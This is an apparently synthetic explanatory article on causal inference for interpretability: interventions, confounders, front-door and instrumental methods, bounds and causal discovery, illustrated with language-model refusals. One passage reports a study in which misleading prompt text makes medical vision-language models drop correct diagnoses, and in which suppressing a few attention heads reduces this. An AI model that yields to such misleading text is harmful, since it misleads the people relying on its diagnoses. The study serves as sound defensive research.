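# Causal inference for neural networks with hidden variables and random outputs

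## Causal models and how they describe a neural network

Causal inference is a set of methods for working out what causes what. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define it as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and add that it needs assumptions beyond those of a purely statistical analysis. Epidemiologists use it to study whether a drug saves lives, and economists use it to study how a tax affects employment. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs, have adopted the same methods. They treat the network as a system of causes and effects, change a value inside it, and observe the effect on the output.

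Such an experiment is harder to interpret than it looks because some of the causes are hidden and the outcomes are partly random. Researchers in medicine and economics have long faced both problems when inferring causes.

### Seeing and doing

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes and, where needed, a noise term. The model gives only probabilities for exogenous variables, whose causes it does not describe.

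Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, work through a medical example with three recorded variables: Z, whether a patient has high blood pressure; X, whether the patient takes a certain drug; and Y, whether the patient survives. A quarter of the patients also have a natural resistance to the disease, which nobody records. The functions work like this:

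- Z: 95% of resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no one else does.
- X: doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest.
- Y: with the drug, resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others.

The drug looks good in the records because the doctors gave it mostly to resistant patients. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, against 32% of those who did not. Suppose a health official forces the drug on everybody. In the model, this means replacing the function for X with X = 1 and leaving everything else unchanged. Survival falls to 25%, because only the resistant patients live through the treatment. If the official bans the drug instead, 40% survive.

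The official's action is an intervention, written do(X = 1). An intervention sets a variable by force, which cuts it off from its usual causes. P(Y | X = 1) is the survival rate among patients who happened to take the drug, and P(Y | do(X = 1)) is the rate if everyone has to take it. The two can differ even when X has no effect on Y. Suppose someone rolls two dice and reports their sum, X, and let Y be the difference between the dice. If the reported sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so the difference is 0. But if we intervene by making the person report "2" whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 with probability 1/6.

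In the medical example, resistance is a confounder, a common cause of two variables (taking the drug and surviving) that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Blood pressure is a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part or all of its effect. Resistance influences the prescription only through blood pressure. An estimand is the exact quantity that a study is meant to measure. The official's estimand is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)), which equals minus 15 percentage points. An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence and the stated assumptions together determine its value uniquely.

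Often they do not. Bareinboim and colleagues give a small example in which half the patients take the treatment, and half recover whether or not they take it. In one model that fits these records, the treatment does nothing. In another, treatment and recovery depend on two hidden fair coins, A and B. Patients take the treatment only when the coins match. They recover if A is heads, and also if they take the treatment when A is tails and B is heads. The records never include that last case, because patients don't take the treatment when the coins differ. Both models therefore produce the same records, and collecting more of them would not distinguish the two. But if everyone were made to take the treatment, half would recover under the first model and three quarters under the second.

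### Three levels of causal question

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019): association, intervention and counterfactual. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular observed case if something had been different. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to language models in *Position*, using the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Their questions are about activations, the numbers or vectors a network computes internally while processing an input.

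| Level | Question about refusals | What a "yes" supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Do these activations differ between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers? | The activations predict refusal |
| Intervention | Does the refusal rate change when a researcher overwrites these activations? | Overwriting them changes refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this one harmful prompt. Would it have refused if the activations had been different? | The change would have produced a refusal in this run, with nothing implied about other prompts |

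Evidence from a lower level is not, in general, enough to answer a question from a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that if someone draws a causal model at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability is zero that its lower-level facts determine all of its higher-level facts.

The step from intervention to counterfactual is harder to picture. Suppose a perfect trial finds that half the patients given a drug recover, as do half the patients not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have recovered. Both models predict the same trial results, but they disagree about whether a patient who took the drug and died would have survived without it. As Pearl points out, we can't rerun the experiment on the same person without the drug.

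The theorem has exceptions. For example, if Y is a copy of X, with no noise in between, the results of interventions determine the counterfactuals. This exception matters here because a neural network also has no noise between its input and its output scores.

### A transformer in outline

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). Each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately.

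*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of components attached to a residual stream. The stream holds one vector per token position, with hundreds to tens of thousands of entries. Each component computes something from the current stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vectors and everything the components have added so far. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into an output score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

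A fixed formula turns the network's scores into probabilities, and a separate procedure uses them to pick the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how spread out those probabilities are. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

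### The network as a causal model

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as a structural causal model in three equations:

H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2)

X is the input, H1 and H2 are the activations of two successive layers, and Y is the output, for instance a vector of scores. Training determines the three functions that compute H1, H2 and Y, and anyone who has the weights can compute these functions. The input is the only exogenous variable and there are no noise terms, so the input and any intervention together determine every activation and the output.

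The intervention do(H1 = h) replaces the first equation with the constant h, so the output becomes f3(f2(h)) for every input. Setting part of an activation to zero is an intervention of this kind, and so is activation patching, where the new value comes from a run on another input. A "soft" intervention replaces a function with another function. For example, a researcher might replace the computation of a group of units with a simpler linear one.

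In these equations H2 passes on the whole effect of H1. Whether that is true of a transformer depends on what the variables stand for. If H1 and H2 are the entire residual stream after each layer, the chain is right. Most interpretability studies want to know about single components, however, so let A1 and A2 be what each layer adds to the stream, and X the token vectors at the start:

A1 = g1(X), A2 = g2(X + A1), Y = g3(X + A1 + A2)

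Now A1 affects the output directly as well as through A2, which makes it a confounder of A2 and Y. Suppose a researcher finds that A2 predicts refusal almost perfectly. A2 may cause the refusal, or A1 may cause it directly and also affect A2, so that A2 predicts refusal without causing it. Joshi and colleagues raise this worry about predicting refusal from a layer's activations, since an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The researcher can test this by overwriting A2 while leaving A1 alone. If A2 does not cause the refusals, they should continue.

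The equations also describe counterfactuals, which a researcher can compute by running the network again on the same input, overwriting one activation and recording the new scores. A doctor cannot rerun a patient's case in this way to see the effect of a different treatment. Counterfactuals are usually hard to determine because nobody knows the exogenous circumstances of the particular case, but here the only such circumstance is the input, which the researcher has.

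Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. They class patching as evidence about interventions only, and hold that a counterfactual claim also needs a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. Their caution seems too strong for claims about raw activations and scores in a single run, because the network's own equations look like such a model. It is justified for claims about a concept such as "harmfulness", for which no one has written an equation. It is also justified for sampled text. The next token T comes from a further equation, T = s(Y, N), where N is the random draw, and a rerun with a fresh draw may give a different token even without an intervention on the network.

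### What stays hidden

Machine-learning writers call H1 and H2 "hidden layers" only because they sit between input and output. Anyone with the weights can read their values. In causal inference, a hidden variable is one that matters causally but that nobody measures, or that nobody has recognized as a variable. For neural networks, this covers three different situations.

The mildest kind of hidden variable is an unmeasured activation. A study that records only layer 12 and the output leaves out layer 5, which may affect both. Recording layer 5 solves this but takes some storage.

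Recording more does not help when the missing variable is a concept. A model may well distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but its weights do not come with a list of concepts, and no single number need stand for "harmful". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats it as typical for a concept to be spread over many activations, which overlap with those of other concepts. The problem is worse in the residual stream, where nothing marks out the individual coordinates as the natural variables. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

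Unseen causes can also lie outside the network, in the data or the prompt, where even complete access to the weights does not reveal them. If the harmful prompts in a collection are mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, an activation that tracks chemistry will appear to track harm. An outside researcher may also not see the whole prompt, since companies often put their own instructions before the user's message.

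### Where randomness comes in

The equations have no noise inside the network, so chance has to enter somewhere else. It enters in four places:

- The choice of inputs. X varies from prompt to prompt, and an average effect is always an average over some collection of prompts.
- Token sampling, the N in the equation above. A program can repeat a draw by fixing the seed of its random number generator.
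- The training seed. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, so a second training run gives different functions f1, f2 and f3. A finding about one network need not hold for its twin.
- Hardware arithmetic. Computers round, and with rounding (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c), so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result.

The last of these can have a noticeable effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models with greedy decoding, which should give the same text every time. Across twelve configurations, they varied only the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size (how many prompts the machine handles together). With a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had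 a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. The accuracy of the two models not built for long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems.

The answers diverged because the most likely next words had nearly equal probabilities. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another configuration, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

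Users of a commercial service cannot hold these conditions fixed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation mainly to server load, which changes the batch size from moment to moment. It argues against the common explanation that the order of additions depends on which processor core finishes first, and Willison (2025) finds this argument convincing. If the lab is right, other users' requests are a hidden cause of a model's answers. Software can remove this variation, but it slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode, which also lets users repeat random draws by seed. In a causal experiment, the ordinary run and the altered run should share the same hardware, number format and batch size. Otherwise some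 of the difference between them may not come from the intervention.

### Why full access is not enough

Even with these nuisances, a network is much easier to experiment on than a brain. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages. A researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without measurement noise, read all the connections and their strengths, and easily switch off a neuron. Researchers in different places can also study the same neuron, whereas no two neuroscientists can study the same brain for long.

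Yet causal claims about networks keep failing, and Joshi and colleagues collect a number of cases. Sometimes a concept is easy to predict from a model's activations, but pushing the activations in the corresponding direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour. In other cases, switching off a circuit (a subset of components that supposedly produces a behaviour) suppresses the behaviour on the test prompts, but the finding does not hold reliably on other kinds of prompts. A predictor trained on activations can even do well on labels that researchers assigned to words at random, so a high score does not show that the model uses the information. When researchers removed various linguistic properties from a model's activations, the drop in its performance did not correlate with how accurately a predictor could identify those properties.

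Geiger and colleagues point out that, in one sense, anyone with a network's weights already knows all the low-level causal facts about it, because the equations are complete. People still want to know whether a much simpler account, stated in terms of concepts, is true of those equations. Perfect access to H1 and H2 does not supply the concepts. It also does not guarantee that only one account fits the experiments, or that a result holds for untried prompts.

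It is hard to say how often published claims go beyond their evidence. Joshi and colleagues made a first attempt to measure this by comparing the level of each claim's wording with the level of its evidence, for 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. For roughly half, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. That figure depends heavily on how they classified verbs. For example, they counted "encodes" as a word that can express a counterfactual claim, but many people who use it probably mean something weaker.

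## Learning causes from observation when some variables are hidden

Suppose a researcher runs a language model on 1,000 prompts and records two variables for each. A is 1 if a certain feature (an activation or pattern of activations that the researcher counts as on or off) is active. Y is 1 if the model refuses the request. Half the prompts are about chemistry (U = 1), but nobody has recorded the topic, so U acts like a hidden fair coin toss. The feature is active on 90% of the chemistry prompts and 10% of the others. The model refuses 80% of the chemistry prompts and 20% of the others. The feature has no effect on refusals. The network is deterministic, so these percentages come from other differences between the prompts. Within each topic, the differences that decide A are independent of those that decide Y.

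| | A = 1, Y = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0 | A = 0, Y = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry (U = 1) | 360 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Other (U = 0) | 10 | 40 | 90 | 360 |
| All prompts | 370 | 130 | 130 | 370 |

The researcher has only the bottom row. The model refuses 74% of the time when the feature is active and 26% of the time otherwise, a difference of 48 percentage points, even though the feature's true effect is zero. More prompts would only make the estimate of this difference more precise. A model with no hidden topic, in which the feature itself raises refusals from 26% to 74%, would produce the same bottom row, so A and Y alone do not identify the effect.

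### Adjusting for a confounder

If the researcher goes back and labels the topics, the problem disappears. Among chemistry prompts the model refuses 80% whether or not the feature is active, and among the others 20%. Averaging over the topics gives the back-door adjustment formula:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ_u P(Y = 1 | A = a, U = u) P(U = u)

For both values of a, this is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The raw figure of 74% is also an average of 80% and 20%, but it weights the topics 90 to 10 because that is their mix among prompts where the feature is active.

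*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) gives a test for which variables to adjust for when estimating the effect of A on Y. The test uses a graph with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way they point, and a back-door path from A to Y is one that begins with an arrow into A. A set of variables is enough to adjust for if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that A affects. A set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path where two arrowheads do not meet. A path where two arrowheads meet is already blocked, and it stays blocked as long as the set leaves out the variable where they meet and everything that variable affects.

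Violating the ban on effects of A can produce misleading results. Suppose a monitor flags every run in which the feature is active or the model refuses, and the researcher studies only flagged runs. The sample includes all 500 runs with the feature active, and the model refused in 74% of them. Of the runs with the feature inactive, the sample includes only the 130 in which the model refused, so their refusal rate is 100% and the feature appears to prevent refusals.

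Adjusting for imperfect labels removes only some of the confounding. If a classifier gets the topic right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to anything else, adjusting for its labels only reduces the apparent effect from 0.48 to about 0.29. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Sood and Shah, 2026) discusses another option: treating the data as a mixture of hidden groups and inferring the groups statistically. This requires assumptions about the form of the mixture. It usually also requires several measurements that each depend on the group, and one A and one Y per prompt are too few.

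### Going through a mediator

Pearl's front-door formula works without any measurement of U. It needs a mediator M that carries the whole effect of A on Y:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ P(Y = 1 | a′, m) P(a′)

The formula combines the effect of A on M with the effect of M on Y. Nothing confounds A and M, so P(m | a) is the first effect. The inner sum gives the second by adjusting for A, which blocks the only confounding path between M and Y, M ← A ← U → Y.

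Suppose M is a later component that is active 80% of the time when A is active and 20% of the time otherwise. M has no effect on refusals, although the refusal rate is about 64% when M is active and 36% when it is not. Among runs with the same value of A, the refusal rate is the same whether or not M is active, so the inner sum is 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.5 for either value of M. The estimated effect of A is therefore correctly zero.

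Pearl illustrates the front-door formula with smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, where an unrecorded gene might cause both a craving for nicotine and cancer. The formula would give the effect of smoking on cancer if smoking caused cancer only through tar and the gene affected tar only through smoking.

Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, find that the front-door formula can still be correct when some of Pearl's conditions fail. The only condition that cannot be relaxed is that M must intercept every directed path from A to Y. Transformers usually break this condition because the residual stream lets a component affect the output directly. The formula also cannot be estimated if M is an exact copy of A, because it requires the refusal rate when A = 1 and M = 0, and no run has those values.

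### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that affects A and has no other connection with Y. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of an airline that wants to know how ticket prices affect sales. Holidays raise both, so higher prices appear to attract customers in the sales records. Fuel costs also change prices but don't affect how many people want to fly, so the airline can use the price changes they cause to estimate the effect of price on sales.

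For the refusal example, let Z be a small formatting change that the researcher adds to half the prompts at random. With the change, the feature is active on all chemistry prompts and 20% of the others. Without it, the figures are 80% and 0%. The estimate is

[P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)] / [P(A = 1 | Z = 1) − P(A = 1 | Z = 0)]

The formatting raises the share of prompts on which the feature is active from 40% to 60%, and the refusal rate stays at 50%. The estimate is 0 / 0.2 = 0.

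*Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (Levis, Bonvini and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements: Z must be associated with A, its assignment must be random or as good as random, and it must have no direct effect on Y. The paper adds that these are not enough to identify the average effect. One can also assume either that the effect is the same for everyone or that Z never pushes A in the wrong direction. Under the second assumption, the ratio is the average effect only among cases whose A responds to Z, here a fifth of the prompts.

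For language models, the requirement about direct effects is the one most likely to fail, because the whole network processes the formatting change. The change may therefore alter refusals without going through the feature.

### The do-calculus

Adjustment and the front-door formula are both consequences of three rules that Pearl published in 1995, known as the do-calculus. Each rule allows one change to an expression, provided that X and W together block every path between Y and Z in a modified graph:

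- Drop an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). Delete the arrows into X before checking the paths.
- Replace an action with an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). Delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
- Drop an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). Delete the arrows into X, and also the arrows into every member of Z that is not a cause of W in the graph that remains.

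To derive the adjustment formula, we first split the target by topic using the law of total probability: P(y | do(a)) = Σ_u P(y | do(a), u) P(u | do(a)). Forcing the feature does not change a prompt's topic, so the rule for dropping an action turns P(u | do(a)) into P(u). No back-door path is open given the topic, so the rule for replacing an action with an observation turns P(y | do(a), u) into P(y | a, u). The result is P(y | do(a)) = Σ_u P(y | a, u) P(u), which has no intervention on the right-hand side.

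*Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012; first published in 2006) proves that if the graph and the distribution of all the observed variables identify an effect, some sequence of the rules will produce a formula for it. A derivation may therefore fail because nobody has found the right sequence or because the effect isn't identifiable, but not because the rules are too weak. An algorithm can carry out the search, so for a known graph the question of identifiability has a definite answer.

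The result does not extend to every kind of data. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) considers a hidden variable that affects X and Z, while X affects W and Z affects T. One dataset records X with Z, another X with T, and a third Z with W. No dataset records W with T, and the goal is to find their joint distribution. In the paper's binary example, the correlation between W and T equals the X–T correlation times the Z–W correlation, divided by the X–Z correlation. If X and Z are uncorrelated, this formula gives 0/0, but the correlation between W and T is zero. The data therefore always determine the answer, but the paper proves that no single formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division gives it in every case. The do-calculus produces only such formulas, so when a study combines partial datasets, failing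 to find a do-calculus derivation does not show that the effect is unidentifiable.

### Bounds

When the topic is unrecorded and there is no mediator or instrument, the data still rule out some values of the effect. If the feature were always active, the outcome would stay the same in the runs where it was already active, which are the 37% where the model refused and the 13% where it complied. In the other 50% of runs the feature was inactive, and anywhere from none to all of these could become refusals. The refusal rate under do(A = 1) is therefore between 37% and 87%. By the same reasoning, the rate under do(A = 0) is between 13% and 63%. The effect is at least 0.37 − 0.63 = −0.26 and at most 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74.

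The economist Charles Manski developed this method. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the interval is always as wide as the range of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome the width is 1, so the interval always includes zero, and data on A and Y alone can never prove that there is an effect.

Further assumptions narrow the interval. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes two common ones. If activating the feature never prevents a refusal, the effect cannot be negative, which leaves 0 to 0.74. If prompts that naturally activate the feature are at least as likely to be refused as other prompts, whether the feature is forced on or off, then the raw difference of 0.48 is an upper bound. Together the assumptions give 0 to 0.48. Both are true in the example, but the researcher could not check them from A and Y.

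The formatting change also helps bound the effect, even without the extra assumptions that the ratio needs. The researcher can compute bounds on each refusal rate separately for the prompts with and without the change, and keep the tighter ones. The effect then lies between −0.16 and 0.64. A result of Alexander Balke and Pearl, which Levis and colleagues build on, shows that these are the tightest bounds possible here. Levis and colleagues prove that when Z is random, using additional information about the cases can tighten the bounds but never loosen them.

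An interval from −0.16 to 0.64 does little to help someone decide whether a feature causes refusals. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) argues for reporting such intervals because a single number would rest on assumptions that the data cannot test. Bounds also show how much of a conclusion comes from each assumption.

### Refuting a hidden-variable model

Some data rule out a whole class of hidden-variable models, no matter what the hidden variable is or how complicated it is.

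Suppose a researcher proposes Z as an instrument for A. When Z = 0, 70% of runs have A = 0 and Y = 0. When Z = 1, 60% of runs have A = 0 and Y = 1. If Z is a valid instrument, it affects Y only through A, so in each run, setting A to 0 would give the same value of Y whether Z is 0 or 1. The Z = 0 data show that this value is 0 in at least 70% of runs, and the Z = 1 data show that it is 1 in at least 60%. Since Z was random, both percentages refer to the same population, but they add up to 130%, so Z is not a valid instrument.

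Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a paper that first appeared in 1995, gives the general form, the instrumental inequality. For every value a of A,

Σ_y max_z P(A = a, Y = y | Z = z) ≤ 1

A violation means that Z either has a direct effect on Y or shares a cause with it. The formatting change passes the test, with the sums that the inequality restricts well below 1, but many invalid instruments would pass too. *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs* (2012) notes that the inequality captures everything testable when all three variables are binary, but not when Z has three values. If A is continuous, there is nothing to test, because some valid-instrument model fits any data. This is a serious limitation for neural networks, whose activations are close to continuous. Rounding an activation to "on" or "off"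 does not solve the problem, since Z might then affect Y through differences in strength that the rounding hides.

Pearl describes the inequality as a relative of Bell's inequality in physics. In the usual experiment, two distant laboratories each receive one of a pair of particles, choose between two measurement settings at random, and get +1 or −1. Suppose a hidden common cause fixed in advance what each particle would give under each setting, a or a′ in one laboratory and b or b′ in the other. Then consider

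ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2. Quantum theory allows values up to about 2.83, and physicists have repeatedly measured values above 2. No hidden common cause can explain those results unless it is connected with the choice of settings or one laboratory influences the other.

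### Finding the graph

So far the researcher has known which arrows are possible. Causal discovery tries to work out the graph from data. The methods most relevant here test which variables are independent of each other, with or without conditioning on other variables, and look for graphs that explain the pattern. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) names the FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) as the standard method when there may be hidden variables.

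FCI begins by linking every pair of variables. It removes the link between two variables if it finds that they are independent given some set of the others. Then it looks for places where two arrowheads must meet, and applies further rules to orient more of the links. Each end of a link gets an arrowhead, a tail or a circle. An arrowhead at A on the link between A and Y means A does not cause Y. A circle there means the data do not determine whether A causes Y.

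Given only A and Y from the refusal example, FCI returns a link with circles at both ends, which means that A may cause Y, Y may cause A, or something hidden may cause both. Adding the formatting change Z narrows the possibilities. Z and Y are independent, since the model refuses 50% of the time with or without the change. But among runs where the feature is active, the model refuses 70% of the time with the change and 80% without it, so Z and Y become dependent once A is fixed. This happens when the links from Z and Y both have arrowheads at A. FCI therefore places an arrowhead at A on its link with Y, which correctly rules out the feature as a cause of refusals. FCI leaves open whether refusals cause the feature or the two have a hidden common cause. The researcher can rule out the first, because the network computes the feature before it produces the refusal.

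This conclusion depends on the faithfulness assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from coincidence. Suppose the feature did raise the refusal rate by 30 percentage points. The formatting change activates the feature in an extra 20% of runs, so it would raise refusals by 6 points through the feature. If the formatting also lowered refusals by 6 points directly, Z and Y would again be independent, and FCI's output could wrongly indicate that the feature has no effect on refusals.

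*A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) gives the linear version of this failure. X affects Y with strength a, Y affects Z with strength b, and X affects Z directly with strength c. If ab + c = 0, X and Z are uncorrelated even though X affects Z both directly and through Y. The paper calls such cases very rare, which is reasonable if the three strengths are unrelated. It is less reasonable for a trained network, because training adjusts all the strengths together and could favor a component that offsets another.

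### Why determinism breaks faithfulness

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations as another cause of failure, along with cancellation and "exclusive or" relations, where two causes have an effect only in combination. Determinism is the main difficulty for neural networks because every activation is an exact function of the input.

Suppose H1 and H2 in a network both copy a binary input X, and the output Y depends on only one of them. H1 and H2 are equal in every run, so once either is known, the other adds no information about Y. We therefore can't tell from the data whether Y depends on H1, H2 or some combination of them, because all of these produce identical records.

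Discovery algorithms can reach wrong conclusions, which is worse than remaining undecided. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) considers a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X. The PC algorithm, a relative of FCI that assumes no hidden variables, removes the link between Y and Z because it finds them independent given X. It also removes the link between X and Z because it finds them independent given Y. This leaves Z with no causes, although X and Y both predict it.

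Near-copies cause a milder version of the problem. According to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), they are to be expected wherever a vector's entries are almost indistinguishable, as with neighboring points on a climate map. If H2 differs from H1 on one prompt in a thousand, only those prompts help tell them apart, and those prompts may also be unusual in other ways.

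Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, show that sometimes no causal graph fits. Let X be a list of numbers, M their average, and Y equal to M plus noise. Then Y is independent of X given M, and also of M given X. If both independences came from blocked paths in a graph, Y would have to be independent of X and M together, which it isn't. The same problem arises in any graph that includes both detailed activations and a summary of them.

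Their alternative, the factored space model, does not use a graph. It starts from a set of independent factors, like separate dice, and treats every variable as a function of them. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors needed to compute it. In the refusal example, the factors are the topic, the other details that decide whether the feature is active, and the other details that decide whether the model refuses. The histories of A and Y both contain the topic, so the two variables can be correlated. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the histories of two variables share no factors exactly when the variables are independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors.

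The theorem also covers independence given some information, with a more careful definition of history. For example, if two coins are known to match, the history of each coin includes both. The model also describes copies correctly. Once H1 is known, its copy H2 is a constant, so H2 has an empty history and is independent of everything, and vice versa. But because H1 and H2 have the same history, a researcher can't use the model to determine which one the output depends on unless someone makes the copies differ.

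### What each level of access allows

A researcher who has only a model's prompts and answers cannot learn anything about the effect of A, because A is not in the records. Choosing the prompts helps the researcher estimate the effect of the prompt on the answer, but not the effect of A. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures of three handwritten digits in which the color of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit so that color and shape no longer matched, the classifiers disagreed with the shape-based label 26% of the time. More pictures of the original kind would not have revealed this. The researchers prove that any method limited to such data has a worst-case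 error rate of at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data perfectly. Their procedure picks edits on which the remaining explanations disagree, and it needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a classifier was responding to. Its result is guaranteed only if the true explanation is among the candidates at the start.

If the activations can be read, A is recorded and all the methods above become available. The researcher can adjust for other activations, or train a classifier to detect the topic from them, which is one use of the probing methods described in the next section. But adjusting for too little leaves some confounding, as with the classifier that was 90% accurate. Adjusting for the entire preceding layer removes the confounding, but that layer determines A, so A does not vary among runs with the same preceding values and its effect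 cannot be estimated. Useful adjustments are somewhere between these extremes, and the researcher cannot tell where from the recordings. Training a second neural network to reproduce the recordings does not help. Xia, Lee and colleagues, in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, prove that fitting observational data, however well, almost never guarantees correct predictions about interventions unless the network's builders supply causal assumptions.

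A researcher who can write to activations can set A to 1 on all 1,000 prompts, whatever their topic, so that A no longer carries information about the topic. The refusal rate is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Setting A to 0 gives the same rate, so the researcher correctly concludes that A does not affect the refusal rate, even without knowing that U exists. In the graph, setting A deletes the arrow from U to A, which removes every back-door path. The researcher can also separate copies by setting H1 to 0 and leaving H2 at 1.

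Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *CRAFT*, a study of medical models that read both images and text. A misleading sentence in the prompt can make such a model abandon a correct diagnosis. To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers suppressed heads and measured the change in the answers. They point out that ranking heads by activity would mix up causes with correlates, since features such as ambiguity in the image can affect both a head and the answer. Suppressing fewer than 1% of all heads reduced the rate at which models followed the misleading text by up to 41 percentage points. This result does not depend on a full list of confounders.

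Forcing A removes confounding only for the effect of A. If the researcher forces A and then records a later component M, the topic may still cause the correlation between M and Y. To estimate M's own effect, the researcher has to force M as well or adjust for confounders. Separating the part of A's effect that goes through M from the part that does not requires mediation formulas, which belong with the discussion of activation patching.

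Observational methods are also still necessary for causes that nobody can set, such as users' past behavior or the training data of a finished model. For interpretability, the most important cause of this kind is a concept. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream to make the model treat a request as harmful. Because the researcher has set the activations, their effect on refusals is free of confounding. That effect may differ from the effect of the concept, because the same vector may also change the model's tone or its guess about the topic. The edit is only an instrument for the concept, so it has to meet an instrument's requirements, including that it affects the output only through the concept.

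## Finding the variables that a network's activations represent

Adjustment, instrumental variables and interventions all require a list of variables, and a neural network does not come with one. A researcher has to work out which activations, or combinations of activations, represent concepts.

Suppose a model keeps track of how harmful a request is and how much it concerns chemistry, and stores both in two neurons (a neuron here is a single entry of an activation vector):

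n1 = harm + chem, n2 = harm − chem

Each neuron responds to both harm and chemistry, so someone who looks only at single neurons will find neither variable. Harm is exactly (n1 + n2)/2, and chem is exactly (n1 − n2)/2.

### Candidate units

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability research by the unit each study treats as a causal variable. Every choice of unit involves an assumption about how the network stores information.

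| Unit | What choosing it assumes | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layer | Knowing where information passes is enough | A layer mixes everything the model has computed so far |
| Attention head or MLP | The network divides its work along the lines of its architecture | One component may do several jobs |
| Neuron | Concepts line up with single coordinates | Many neurons respond to unrelated inputs |
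| Direction (a weighted sum of neurons) | A concept is one number, with the same weights on every input | The weights come from a separate tool |
| Subspace (several directions together) | A concept needs several numbers | There are too many subspaces to try them all |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary | The dictionary depends on its size and on chance |

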